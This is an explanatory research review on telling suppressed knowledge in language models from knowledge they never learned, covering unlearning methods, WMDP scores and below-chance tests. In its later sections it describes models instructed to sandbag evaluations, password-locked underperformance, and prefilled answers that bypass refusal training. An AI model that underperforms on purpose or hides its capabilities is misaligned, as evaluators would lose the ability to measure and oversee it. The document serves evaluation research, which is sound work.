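# Telling suppressed knowledge from absent knowledge by how a language model answers

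## Ways a model can fail to answer: never taught, unlearned or trained to refuse

A large language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from a very large body of text. Most of the facts it can supply come from this first stage of training, called pretraining. Developers sometimes want a model to lack some of that knowledge because the text was private or copyrighted, or because it could help someone build a weapon. They can leave the text out of pretraining. They can also train the finished model further, either to behave as if it had not learned the text (*unlearning*) or to decline requests on the topic even if it could answer them (*refusal training*). In all three cases the model fails questions on the topic, and an evaluator cannot tell from the failure alone which one happened. The difference matters because a persistent user may still get hidden knowledge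 out of a model that scored badly on a test.

When asked who Harry Potter's two best friends are, Meta's Llama 2 chat model names Ron Weasley and Hermione Granger. After Eldan and Russinovich (2023) unlearned the novels from that model in *Who's Harry Potter?*, it named "a talking cat and a dragon" instead. A model whose developers had filtered the novels and everything written about them out of its training data would also have to invent two friends, and might well give an equally generic answer. A model trained to refuse may be easy to recognise if it replies that it cannot discuss the books, but developers can also train it to reply "I don't know", which is the right reply for a model that was never trained on the books.

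### How each treatment works

Filtering removes information from the training data before a model is trained. To build models without knowledge related to biological weapons, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, first used another language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. A text search then flagged every pretraining document that contained at least two of those terms, 8.42% of the total. The stricter version of the pipeline discarded all the flagged documents, while the fuller version used a small classifier to score them and discarded only those above a threshold. The team then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the remaining data. Such a model is a *never-learned model*, meaning that its training data did not contain the facts in question or that its developers filtered them out. The filter can still miss some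 of those facts, since a relevant document that uses none of the listed terms stays in.

Unlearning starts with a trained model and two collections of text. The *forget set* contains what the model should lose, and the *retain set* contains material on which its performance should stay the same. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2025) define the general method as minimizing a forget loss plus a weighted retain loss, where a loss is a quantity that training reduces. Methods differ mainly in the forget loss.

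The oldest of them, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by adjusting the model's internal numbers, its weights, to make the forget set less probable rather than more probable. Eldan and Russinovich point out that much of any book is ordinary language, so penalising the word "Harry" after "Hello. My name is" mostly damages the model's grasp of "my name is". Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, note that the loss has no lower bound, and the pressure to lower a text's probability stays about as strong after that probability has fallen almost to zero. The weights therefore keep changing, and the model soon writes gibberish on every subject.

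Eldan and Russinovich trained on replacement answers instead of using gradient ascent. They compiled about 1,500 names and expressions peculiar to the novels, gave each a bland substitute ("Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy"), and trained the model to continue the original text as it would have continued the bland version. They combined this with a comparison between the model and a copy they had trained further on the books, which showed which tokens the novels made more likely. The final training took about one hour on a single GPU, while pretraining took more than 184,000 GPU-hours. An outsider therefore can never rule out this kind of unlearning on the grounds that it takes too much compute.

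Zhang and colleagues proposed a different repair, negative preference optimization (NPO). For a prompt *x* and an answer *y* that the model should forget, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_{\theta}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{orig}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

averaged over the forget set. Here π_θ is the probability that the model under training gives to the answer, π_orig is the probability that the same model gave before unlearning began, and β is a constant that sets how quickly the pressure eases. In words, the loss compares the answer's present probability with its original one and rewards any drop. Each training step equals a gradient-ascent step multiplied by a weight, which is 1 at the start and shrinks towards 0 as the answer becomes improbable. With β at 1, an answer at a tenth of its original probability gets a weight of about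 0.18. The drift slows down, and the model stays fluent.

The stated aim of NPO is a model that behaves like one retrained without the forget set, but its loss formula doesn't include such a model. The loss keeps falling as the probability of the forget-set text falls, even below the probability that a model never trained on that text would assign.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced, works further inside the model. Between input and output a model turns each token into a long list of numbers, its hidden state, which a series of layers revises in turn. RMU picks one layer and trains the model on two demands at once:

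$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}}=\underbrace{\lVert h_{\theta}(t)-c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert^{2}}_{\text{tokens of the forget set}}+\;\alpha\,\underbrace{\lVert h_{\theta}(t)-h_{\text{orig}}(t)\rVert^{2}}_{\text{tokens of the retain set}}$$

with each part averaged over its tokens. The vector **u** is a random direction that stays fixed throughout training, *c* is a constant that stretches it, and α sets how much the retain set counts. On forget-set text the hidden state *h* moves towards the same long random vector whatever the token, which leaves the later layers little to work with; Chen and colleagues print answers from one such model that are hardly language. On retain-set text the hidden state has to stay where it was. Li and colleagues used biology papers and software documents as forget sets and Wikipedia text as the retain set. The method never sees the test questions.

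Circuit breaking, from Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, is a relative of RMU without the random target. Its forget loss is the cosine similarity between the new hidden state and the original one, with negative values set to zero:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CB}}=\max\bigl(0,\;\cos(h_{\theta},h_{\text{orig}})\bigr)$$

A cosine of 1 means the two states point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles, where training stops pushing them apart. A retain term like RMU's preserves the model's other behavior. For models that already refuse well, Zou and colleagues removed the harmful requests from the training examples and kept only the harmful answers, so that the mechanism would activate partway through an answer, after refusal had failed.

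Refusal training targets a model's output without directly targeting its hidden states. Human raters mark responses as safe or unsafe, and training makes the safe ones, often polite refusals, more likely. The effect can be shallow. Zou and colleagues found that the refusal-trained Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters complied with 12.4% of harmful requests when they were unaltered, and with 84.9% when the attacker wrote the opening words of the model's answer. Adding circuit breaking reduced the second figure to 3.3%. These figures measure compliance, not factual accuracy, but a model that starts answering after such a small change had evidently kept the ability to answer.

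### Question forms, log-probability and the WMDP test

The question format affects what an evaluator can see. In a multiple-choice question, the model reads the options along with the question. Li and colleagues count whichever of the letters A to D the model scores highest as its answer, so the model always "answers", even if it would have refused in a conversation. Chance accuracy with four options is 25%. In a *cloze question*, the model doesn't see the options. The evaluator attaches each candidate answer to the question separately and checks which one the model assigns the highest probability. In a free-answer question, the model writes its own response, and a person or another program has to grade it. This is the only one of the three formats in which the evaluator can see that the model refused or wrote nonsense.

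Cloze scoring relies on *log-probability*, the natural logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a text, measured in nats. In figures published by Eldan and Russinovich, Llama 2 before unlearning gave the token "magic" a probability of 0.2241 as the continuation of "Harry Potter studies", a log-probability of about −1.5. After 100 steps of training, the probability was 0.0159, or −4.1. Each nat lost divides the probability by about 2.7, so the fall of 2.6 nats made "magic" about fourteen times less likely. Over the same steps, the harmless continuation "the" rose from 0.0859 to 0.4424. When an answer has several tokens, their log-probabilities are added together, so long answers look improbable merely because they are long. O'Brien and colleagues therefore correct for length when they compare candidates.

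The usual test of hazardous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, which Li and colleagues built with subject experts. The published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 four-option questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions leave out truly dangerous details and instead cover related precursors, components and topics. The unlearning method RMU lowered the biology score of the 34-billion-parameter model Yi from 75.3% to 30.7%, and that of the smaller Zephyr from 63.7% to 31.2%. Zephyr's score on MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%.

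WMDP is still a standard benchmark for unlearning. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), for instance, reports results on its biology and cybersecurity parts. However, O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option scores 46% on the biology questions, so a model can score well above the 25% expected from random guessing without knowing any biology. They cut the set down to 868 questions that three other models had failed to guess from the options alone, and made a cloze version of 1,076 questions.

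### Taught, altered, able to answer

Asking whether a model knows something can mean asking whether it was ever taught the facts, whether someone later altered it to hide them, or whether it can still produce them. People often treat these as the same question, but the answer to one is a poor guide to the others.

A model can fail to answer questions about material it was trained on, even when nobody has suppressed its knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained a comparison model on the full, unfiltered data, which included the relevant text, and stopped when it reached about 50% on WMDP's biology questions. Their filtered models could answer questions on material they had never learned when the prompt included a passage containing the answer.

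Evidence that a model was altered does not prove that it had any knowledge to suppress. The same team applied circuit breaking to models whose training data they had already filtered. An evaluator who found traces of circuit breaking in such a model and concluded that it still held dangerous knowledge would be wrong. Chen and colleagues trained classifiers that recognise an unlearned model from its outputs, in some cases from its answers on unrelated subjects. Their result is good evidence of tampering, but it does not show how much of the lost knowledge anyone could recover.

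### Erased or suppressed?

Researchers disagree about what it means to say that a model "can" still produce knowledge, because the answer depends on which methods they allow for recovering it. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, Dingeto (2026) classifies knowledge as concealed if a prompt, password or other trigger can bring it back without changing the weights, and as erased otherwise. By this test, circuit breaking conceals knowledge, while RMU and NPO erase it.

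Dingeto supports the division by reading from a model's hidden states which of a question's options it recognises as correct. In a circuit-broken version of Google's Gemma 2, the readout found the right option 90% of the time. After RMU, the figure for Gemma 2 fell from 85% to 39%, close to the 35% for questions the model had never been able to answer. An NPO version of Zephyr dropped less, from 91% to 51%, which Dingeto calls partial. Li and colleagues reported something similar in 2024. Simple classifiers trained on the hidden states of RMU models did only slightly better than chance. In a test on just two questions, an automated attack that broke the original Yi in under 50 steps failed on the unlearned version after 2,500.

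Other researchers call the same methods suppression. Dingeto cites four groups, led by Łucki, Hu, Deeb and Che, who argue that RMU and NPO leave the knowledge in place, since light retraining or small edits to the weights recover much of it. But if the retraining text covers the forgotten subject, the model may be learning the facts afresh. Recovery after retraining on unrelated text is better evidence that the knowledge was still there. O'Brien and colleagues found that training on general Wikipedia articles soon undid circuit breaking but had no such effect on the filtered models. Wikipedia articles on other subjects are very unlikely to have taught the missing biology, so it must still have been in the weights of the circuit-broken models.

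Dingeto does not contest the retraining results, and claims only that the knowledge is out of reach while the weights stay unchanged. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about which attacker to worry about. Dingeto's standard is reasonable for a company that keeps its weights private, but it is too generous as a test of what a model still holds, because it counts knowledge as gone if the prompts tried so far have failed to bring it out. *Suppressed knowledge* is better defined as knowledge that a model learned and still holds in a form that can be recovered, including by retraining, but that later training keeps out of its answers. Under this definition, RMU and NPO suppress knowledge wherever brief retraining restores the facts.

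### What an outsider has to go on

Developers could settle much of this by publishing what they did to their models, but they mostly have not. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several developers, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, had mentioned filtering harmful content out of pretraining data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how they removed it, how much they removed, or how they checked the result. Unlearning adds another complication, because a company could, as Li and colleagues suggest, serve the unlearned model to the public and keep the original for approved users such as security researchers. Two people testing a model under the same name could then get different results because they were using different versions.

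An outsider therefore has to infer from a model's behaviour whether it was never taught something, made to unlearn it or trained to refuse. From here on, "evaluator" means someone who can send prompts and read the answers, and sometimes token probabilities, but never sees the weights or hidden states. Li and colleagues describe a member of the public misusing a commercial model as having nearly the same access.

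Results in Dingeto's paper suggest that a model's outputs can sometimes separate a hidden answer from a missing one, although Dingeto maintains that behaviour alone cannot. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a detector that used only the outputs scored 0.86 on the circuit-broken model and 0.845 on a model that other researchers had trained to underperform unless the prompt contained a password. Both models gave their wrong answers with low confidence, which showed in the token probabilities. The detector scored only 0.645 on a model that Dingeto had trained to give wrong answers unless a trigger was present.

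## How a model that never learned the facts answers

A low score or a string of nonsense can come from suppressed knowledge or from ignorance. Such a sign is evidence of suppression only to the extent that suppressed models show it more often than models that never learned the facts. Researchers have trained several models without particular facts, and the answers those models give are not simply random.

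### Weighing a sign

Suppose, with rates invented for the purpose, that 60% of suppressed models answer incoherently on the suppressed topic, and that 10% of never-learned models do so too. An evaluator who starts out thinking the two explanations equally likely, and then sees incoherent answers, should hold odds of 6 to 1 in favour of suppression. The rule behind this is Bayes' theorem in its odds form:

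$$\frac{P(\text{suppressed}\mid\text{sign})}{P(\text{never learned}\mid\text{sign})}=\frac{P(\text{suppressed})}{P(\text{never learned})}\times\frac{P(\text{sign}\mid\text{suppressed})}{P(\text{sign}\mid\text{never learned})}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, here 0.6 divided by 0.1. If never-learned models also answered incoherently 60% of the time, the ratio would be 1 and incoherent answers would not be evidence either way. The result also depends on the starting odds. If the developer is known for filtering its data, an evaluator might start with odds of 1 to 9 that the knowledge was suppressed, and the same incoherent answers would raise them only to 6 to 9, a probability of 40%. Coherent answers are evidence against suppression, and at these rates they would change even odds to 4 to 9.

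Two signs with a ratio of 6 each would give odds of 36 to 1 if they were independent, meaning that within each group of models, those showing one sign were no more likely than the rest to show the other. In tests of language models, the signs will often not be independent. If the correct options in a question set are easy to guess, they are probably easy to guess in French translation too, and a badly damaged model may write nonsense however the question is worded. If the second sign always accompanies the first, it adds no evidence and the odds stay at 6 to 1. It is safer to measure how often models that never learned the facts show both signs together.

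Few rates have been measured, but *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) reports some. Yang and Yeung taught invented facts to nine small models in 45 runs, then tested a statistical screen on versions whose history they knew. The screen flags a model that predicts the target facts too well compared with other invented facts it was never taught. It wrongly flagged 1 of the 45 models that had never learned the facts. It flagged 35 of 45 models in which the facts were suppressed by sending every question that named the subject to an older copy, and 17 of 45 in which they were suppressed by cutting the answer's score by a fixed amount. The likelihood ratios for a flag are therefore 35 and 17, and an evaluator cannot tell which applies without knowing how the developer suppressed the facts.

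Both ratios also depend on a single false alarm. When Yang and Yeung ran the screen on the never-learned models with a different set of question wordings, 2 of the 45 failed, and that rate would halve both ratios. The uncertainty grows quickly with fewer reference models. If 63% of never-learned models show a sign, three picked at random would all lack it about one time in twenty.

### Models trained without the facts

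For hazardous biology, the most useful reference models are those that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data. They match the unfiltered comparison model in size, architecture and amount of training text. Each was trained on 500 billion tokens of web pages, then on 50 billion tokens with more science and more worked questions. The filtering used a list of 6,178 key terms, including virus families, cell lines and laboratory kits. The strong filter discarded every document that a search for these terms flagged, including 9.36% of the documents in the last phase. The weak filter did the same in the first phase but used a classifier to choose what to discard in the last, where it removed 4.96%. On labelled test documents, the term search caught 98% of the relevant ones, but between 42% and 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless. The filtering therefore also removed a good deal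 of ordinary scientific text.

| Training data | All WMDP biology questions | 405 easily guessed questions | 868 robust questions | 1,076 cloze questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.79% | 73.33% | 42.97% | 36.34% |
| Strong filter | 39.91% | 49.14% | 35.37% | 24.44% |
| Weak filter | 41.16% | 56.79% | 33.99% | 26.77% |

A separate table in the paper lists the robust scores as 43.20%, 34.68% and 33.87%, so differences of less than a point mean little. On the cloze questions, both filtered models are at chance, given a sampling error of about 1.3 points. On the robust multiple-choice questions, they score six to seven standard errors above 25%, although the developers had removed almost all of the relevant text. An evaluator who expected an ignorant model to score 25% would conclude that these models had kept some of the knowledge.

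The same mistake can also hide suppression. The models that never learned the facts score about 40% on the full set of biology questions. The two RMU models that Li and colleagues tested scored about 31%, which could be mistaken for the score of a model that doesn't know the answers and made a few lucky guesses. The comparison is loose because the models differ, but one of the RMU models had 34 billion parameters and should, if anything, have been better at guessing.

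O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the filtered models scored low because the filter had also removed practice with the question format. They trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on 98,764 more multiple-choice examples, after running the same term filter over them. Both models gained about 2 points on the robust set, and the gap between them stayed at about 10 points. The models also differed little in general ability, with MMLU scores of 44.92% for the unfiltered model and 43.21% and 44.82% for the filtered ones. The filtered models' pattern of scores therefore seems to reflect missing facts. Circuit breaking on the unfiltered model produced a different pattern, with lower scores than filtering on multiple choice and higher scores on cloze questions.

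None of these models had chat training, so they cannot show how a chatbot answers when it never learned the facts. The best evidence on that comes from *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026). Rathi and Radford removed medical text from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, dropping whole documents for some models and only the medical words and phrases for others. The largest models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, MedMCQA and MedQA-USMLE.

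After chat training, the filtered models gave some answers to health questions that were circular or repetitive and others that were fluent but false. One answer said that a red eye comes from a combination of factors "such as a red eye", and another called bone cysts a type of bacteria and then kept repeating the word "bacteria". A second language model graded the phrase-filtered models' answers as at least three times less coherent and at least ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's. Filtering out whole documents had a milder effect. On ordinary, non-medical instructions, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered model.

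So a lack of knowledge alone can make a model incoherent on one topic and fluent on the rest. We don't know how often this happens in larger models, and a model with 1.8 billion parameters is small. The phrase filter is also unusual, and it leaves gaps in the middle of sentences. Document filtering is closer to what developers have described.

### Shortcuts in the answer options

The filtered models score above 25% on multiple choice, probably because some answers can be guessed from the options alone. Always picking the longest option, for example, gives the right answer 46% of the time. When O'Brien and colleagues showed three other models the options without the question, Meta's Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, chose the right option 54.67% of the time, and the other two did so 51.38% and 50.12% of the time. All three were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions, compared with about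 20 expected from random guessing. Removing those 405 left the 868 "robust" questions.

That removal was less thorough than the name suggests, because it dropped a question only if all three models had guessed it. Subtracting the 405 from each model's total shows that Llama 3.3 still picked the right option for about 34% of the robust questions without reading them, and the other two did so for 29% and 27%. The filtered models' 34% to 35% could therefore come entirely from such guessing, though general biology knowledge or documents the filter missed may also contribute.

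*BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, gives an example of how a model can answer from the options alone. The options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model can pick the soda can because it is the only drink. A more capable model can work out that the other three do not degrade, infer that the question was probably about recycling, and choose the can for a good reason. *BenchMarker* marks a question as flawed only when models find the answer but reconstruct the wrong question, since working out the right question takes some understanding. A model that never read the relevant papers can take either route, so both matter to an evaluator trying to establish how a model answers when it lacks the knowledge.

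Other tests have the same problem as WMDP. On MMMU Pro, which has ten options per question, *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports 51% accuracy from the options alone, compared with 10% for random guessing. The paper also suggests that the problem gets worse when language models write the wrong options, which is increasingly common.

An evaluator can easily estimate how much the answer options give away by showing a model the options without the question. The result is only a rough guide to what a model that never learned the facts would score, because a model that can exploit a shortcut doesn't always do so when it can also read the question. It is better to run this check on several other models than on the one under test, which may know the subject and recognise the true statement among the options.

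Training can even raise a score without teaching any correct facts. O'Brien and colleagues had another model rewrite the relevant biology papers to make them wrong, and mixed the results into the last phase of training. They expected this to make the filtered models do worse, but the models often did better. They guess that text about biology, even false text, made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit the shortcuts.

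### Facts a model can work out

Even without answer options, a model may give a fairly high probability to a correct answer it was never taught. TOFU, a common test of unlearning, consists of questions and answers about fictitious authors, so a model can only have learned the answers from TOFU itself. Yang and Yeung examined a version of the small model Phi-1.5 that its developers had trained on nine-tenths of TOFU, withholding the rest. Its loss was about 0.5 to 2 nats on the withheld answers and about 8 nats on newly invented questions. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to a probability of about 14%, and 8 nats to about 1 in 3,000.

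Yang and Yeung attribute the low loss to style. The withheld answers resemble the ones the model read, so it can predict much of their wording without knowing anything about the author being asked about. With real subjects, a model may also be able to derive the facts from related knowledge. For example, a model that has read general virology may be able to work out the findings of a paper it never read, and its correct answer would then not be evidence that anybody had suppressed its knowledge of the paper.

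This limits what an evaluator can establish without a reference model. If two situations gave identical measurements, including the model's loss on facts it never saw, but the remaining training data implied the target fact in only one of them, a never-learned model would find the fact easy in that situation and hard in the other. Any rule based on those measurements alone would set the same threshold for both, which would be wrong for at least one. Yang and Yeung prove a formal version of this for methods that select the best unlearned model from a group. Such a method can be right in every case only if the measurements determine how hard a never-learned model would find the facts.

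They also propose a way to tell the two situations apart. Write ℓ for the average loss on the target facts *F*. The quantity of interest is how much harder a never-learned model finds them than a model that learned them, and the estimate replaces the never-learned model with the base model, the one that existed before anybody taught the facts:

$$G=\ell_{\text{never learned}}(F)-\ell_{\text{taught}}(F),\qquad \hat{G}=\ell_{\text{base}}(F\mid E)-\ell_{\text{taught}}(F)$$

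Here *E* is the supporting evidence, which the evaluator puts in the prompt. If the base model can work out the fact after reading the evidence, a model trained on that evidence probably can too, and the estimate falls towards zero. The estimate ranked 25 test settings with known true values almost correctly (rank correlation 0.97), but it was off by 1.7 nats on average. It is therefore accurate enough to separate facts a model can infer from facts it cannot, but too coarse for finer distinctions. It also requires access to both a base model and a model that still answers.

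### How much two retrainings differ

Building a reference model is a partly random process, so two models that never learned a fact can assign it different probabilities. Yang and Yeung rebuilt never-learned models from scratch three times in each of five model families and compared their losses on each fact. For each family, they reported the gap in loss that 90% of the facts stayed within. The median gap across families was 0.93 nats, with a range of 0.82 to 2.92. In the median family, one fact in ten therefore differed in probability by more than a factor of 2.5 between two models that had never learned it. In Qwen, the family with the most variation, the factor was about 18.

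Kaleem (2026) measured the same noise in another way in *Compared to What?*. He invented 156 people and gave each one of twelve birth cities. He trained GPT-2 Small and a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters on some of these people and withheld 48 others, repeating the training three times. The models named the right city for 2% to 6% of the withheld people. Guessing would be right for 8.3%, which is one to three more people. He also compared the repeats' answer probabilities with each other, on a scale where 0.5 means that two models are indistinguishable. The GPT-2 repeats scored between 0.44 and 0.56, and the Qwen3 repeats between 0.37 and 0.63, so a score inside these ranges is not evidence for or against suppression.

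A model can also give the correct answer a very low probability because it never learned the fact. In Kaleem's results, the never-taught models gave the correct city an average log-probability of −9.0 in GPT-2 and −11.4 in Qwen3, roughly 1 in 8,000 and 1 in 90,000. A model that spread its probability evenly over the twelve cities would give each 1 in 12, but nothing restricted the models to those cities, and they gave most of the probability to other words. A log-probability of −10 is therefore normal for a fact the model never learned, though it may look like active suppression.

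### When no reference model exists

Few commercial models have a twin that never learned the facts in question, and building one is expensive, so most evaluators will have to use a substitute. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models, which are small by commercial standards, under a compute contract worth $476,000.

The easiest baseline to obtain is a set of control facts, which the evaluator invents in the same form as the target facts and asks the same model about. Using the same model accounts for its size, training and general damage. Kaleem included 48 control people whom he never taught to any model. After NPO on GPT-2, the log-probability of the forgotten cities was about 24 and 26.5 nats below the never-taught model's in two runs. For the control people, it had also fallen, by about 16 and 17 nats. Nearly two-thirds of the drop was therefore general damage rather than an effect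 specific to the forgotten facts.

The number of control facts matters as well. The screen that Yang and Yeung use ranks target and control facts together. With *m* target facts and *n* controls, the smallest p-value it can possibly produce is one divided by the number of ways to choose *m* items from *m* + *n*. To flag anything among *K* models at a significance level α, an evaluator therefore needs

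$$\frac{1}{\binom{m+n}{m}}\le\frac{\alpha}{K}$$

With four target facts and four controls, the smallest possible p-value is 1/70. Screening 20 models requires a p-value of 1/400 or less, so the screen cannot flag any model, however strong the evidence. Using sixteen controls lowers the smallest possible p-value to 1/4,845 and takes only a few more prompts. For a single model at the usual 5% level, three target facts and three controls are the minimum.

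Invented controls are unreliable when a model can infer the target facts. On TOFU, with 40 target facts and 40 controls, the screen rejected all 16 unlearned models in each of three runs. Behaving like the retrained model would not have let any of them pass, because the target facts are far easier for that model than the controls. Real facts published after a model's training data ended make less artificial controls, if the evaluator can be sure of the date.

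A sibling model, with the same architecture and training but without the relevant text, avoids that problem because it can infer whatever the remaining text allows. But what it learns depends on how the text is filtered. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained siblings with between 113 million and about 1 billion parameters on text without medical content. Dropping whole documents raised the loss on correct medical answers by 1.24 to 1.39 over the unfiltered model, while filtering individual words and phrases raised it by 2.39 to 3.04. Both kinds of sibling count as never having learned the facts, but they would set quite different standards for how such a model answers.

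Filters also miss some of the documents they are meant to remove. Glarou and Jaggi estimate that 15% of medical documents would have stayed in the training data at the threshold that best balanced missed documents against false alarms. They chose a stricter threshold that removed 99% of medical documents, but more than half of the documents it discarded were not medical. An evaluator who uses a sibling model should find out which kind of threshold its developers chose.

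An older model from the same developer can stand in for one that never learned the facts, if it predates them. This works for recent events and discoveries, but not for long-published virology, which the older model will have been trained on too. The older model also lacks all the other newer material its successor learned. In the experiments of Yang and Yeung, the base model had a loss of 6.6 nats on the facts that a properly retrained model was supposed to know, while the retrained model's loss was 2.4. Any target fact that follows from such newer material will be harder for the older model than for an up-to-date model that was never taught that fact.

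Older models and invented controls therefore tend to make a model that never learned the facts seem more ignorant than it is, while a sibling model whose data filter let some of the facts through makes it seem less ignorant. In an accuracy test, a substitute that is too ignorant makes an ordinary never-learned model appear to still have the knowledge. In a probability test, it can hide the fact that suppression has pushed an answer's probability too low. An evaluator who has both kinds of substitute can treat their results as rough upper and lower bounds.

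## Multiple-choice scores below chance

A person who knows none of the answers to a four-option test should get about a quarter of them right by guessing. To score well below a quarter, the person has to recognise the right answers and avoid them. A score below 25% is weaker evidence of suppressed knowledge in a language model than in a person, although an evaluator can obtain it without seeing any token probabilities. Models that know many of the answers seldom score below chance even when told to do badly, and several of the scores below 25% in research on unlearning result from how researchers counted the answers.

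### Tests for feigned memory loss

The argument comes from forensic neuropsychology, where examiners have to tell real memory loss from pretence. In a forced-choice symptom validity test, an examiner might show someone some pictures, then later pair each with a new picture and ask which of the two they saw before. The person has to choose, even if they claim to remember nothing. With 50 such questions, someone with no memory of the pictures would get about 25 right by guessing, and 18 or fewer only about 3% of the time.

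*Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) applies the idea to language models and summarises the clinical experience with it. On a two-option test, a score significantly below chance is near-certain evidence that the person chose wrong answers deliberately. Few people who feign impairment score that low (Cacioli gives no rate), because missing more questions than a healthy person would is enough to look impaired. The absence of a below-chance score is therefore very weak evidence against feigning, so examiners combine several tests.

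### The binomial test

If a model guesses on *n* four-option questions, the number it gets right follows a binomial distribution with a mean of *n*/4 and a standard deviation of √(3*n*/16). For the 868 robust biology questions that O'Brien and colleagues selected, the mean is 217 and the standard deviation about 12.8. The probability of getting 195 or fewer right is

$$P(X\le 195)\approx\Phi\!\left(\frac{195.5-217}{12.76}\right)=\Phi(-1.69)\approx 0.046$$

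where Φ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the given value. For 196 or fewer it is just over 5%. The highest score that counts as significantly below chance, at the 5% level and one-sided, is therefore 195 out of 868, or 22.5%.

Suppose a model recognises and avoids the right answer on a share *k* of the questions and guesses on the rest. It gets none of the first group right and a quarter of the second, so its expected score is (1 − *k*)/4.

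| Share of answers avoided (*k*) | Expected number right | Probability that the test detects it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 206 | 20% |
| 10% | 195 | 51% |
| 15% | 184 | 83% |
| 20% | 174 | 97% |

The test is sensitive on paper, but it assumes that the model never lets a right answer slip. If the model also answers a share *h* of the questions correctly because it knows them, the expected score becomes

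$$\frac{1}{4}+\frac{3h}{4}-\frac{k}{4}$$

and each answer that slips through cancels out three that the model avoided. A model that hides 30% of the answers and gives away 10% scores exactly 25%.

The test also needs more questions when each question has more options. To detect avoidance half the time with *m* options per question, an evaluator needs about 2.7(*m* − 1)/*k*² questions. For a model that avoids 10% of the answers (*k* = 0.1), that is about 270 questions with two options, 810 with four and 2,400 with ten. An evaluator who runs the test on several models or subjects also needs a stricter threshold, because twelve separate tests at the 5% level give at least one false alarm 46% of the time.

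### Models told to underperform

Cacioli tested whether scores below chance could reveal that a model was deliberately underperforming. He took 500 questions each in physics, law, psychology and economics from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, so chance was 10%. Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters), Llama 3 (8 billion) and Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion) answered the questions once normally and once after an instruction to underperform deliberately, as if they were much weaker models. He decided beforehand that the idea would pass if at least three of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored significantly below 10%.

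None of the twelve combinations of model and subject scored significantly below chance. The lowest score was 15.6%, for Llama 3 on law, compared with 26.4% when it answered normally. To count, a combination had to score about 6% or less, a strict threshold because it allowed for twelve tests, but even a threshold of 10% would have given the same result. Eight of the twelve results are uninformative, because Qwen and Phi mostly did not follow the instruction to do badly and repeated between 61% and 89% of their normal answers. Only Llama 3 followed it to any great extent, and it did so by choosing letters in the middle of the list more often. It chose E for 31.8% of the questions and F for 26.1%, up from about 11% and 10%. On physics questions whose right answer was E, the instruction raised its accuracy by 32.7 percentage points.

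A more specific instruction, to choose the option least likely to be right, worked much better on two models. Qwen's accuracy fell as low as 2.4% and Phi's as low as 3.0%. Each score is based on only about 167 questions. By an exact binomial calculation, four of the eight scores for Qwen and Phi pass Cacioli's threshold. So these models could recognise right answers and avoid them, but a general request to underperform did not make them do it. Llama 3 stayed above 10% under every instruction in this experiment.

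A follow-up paper, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026), tested whether Llama 3 favoured the letter E itself or something about the options listed there. It used the same models and the same 2,000 questions, but rotated each question's options by a random number of places, so that those at the end moved round to the front. When told to underperform, Llama 3 chose E for 51.2% of the questions in their original order and for 49.9% after the rotation. In the second case, it was right on 72.1% of the questions whose correct answer had moved to E and on 4.3% of those whose correct answer had moved to A.

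However, Llama 3 failed the main test that Cacioli had specified in advance, which required it to give the same letter before and after the move on more than half of the questions. It did so on only 37.3%. Its overall preference for E was stable, but the content of the options still affected which questions it answered with E.

A model told directly to avoid the right answer can still fail to score significantly below chance. In a third experiment in *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation*, Cacioli (2026) told the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 to work out the most likely answer and then choose a different one. The models chose option I in 99.9% and 87.4% of their answers, respectively, and scored 9.9% and 12.8%. Both had also chosen I every time when given only the answer format and no question.

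These were small models following a prompt. Larger models may be better at avoiding right answers, and unlearning works differently from an instruction. Still, under the general instruction to underperform in the first experiment, Llama 3's accuracy fell by 11 to 19 points in each of the four subjects but stayed above chance. A score above chance therefore does not rule out suppressed knowledge.

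### A favourite letter and an uneven answer key

The same habit can cause false alarms. If A is the right answer to only 20% of the 868 questions, a model that always answers A gets 174 right even without reading them, well below the threshold of 195. Models often prefer certain positions even when they answer honestly. Cacioli cites two studies from 2024 that found this, and one traced it mainly to a preference for particular letter tokens. A model that never learned the material has little else to base its answers on, so it could easily show such a preference.

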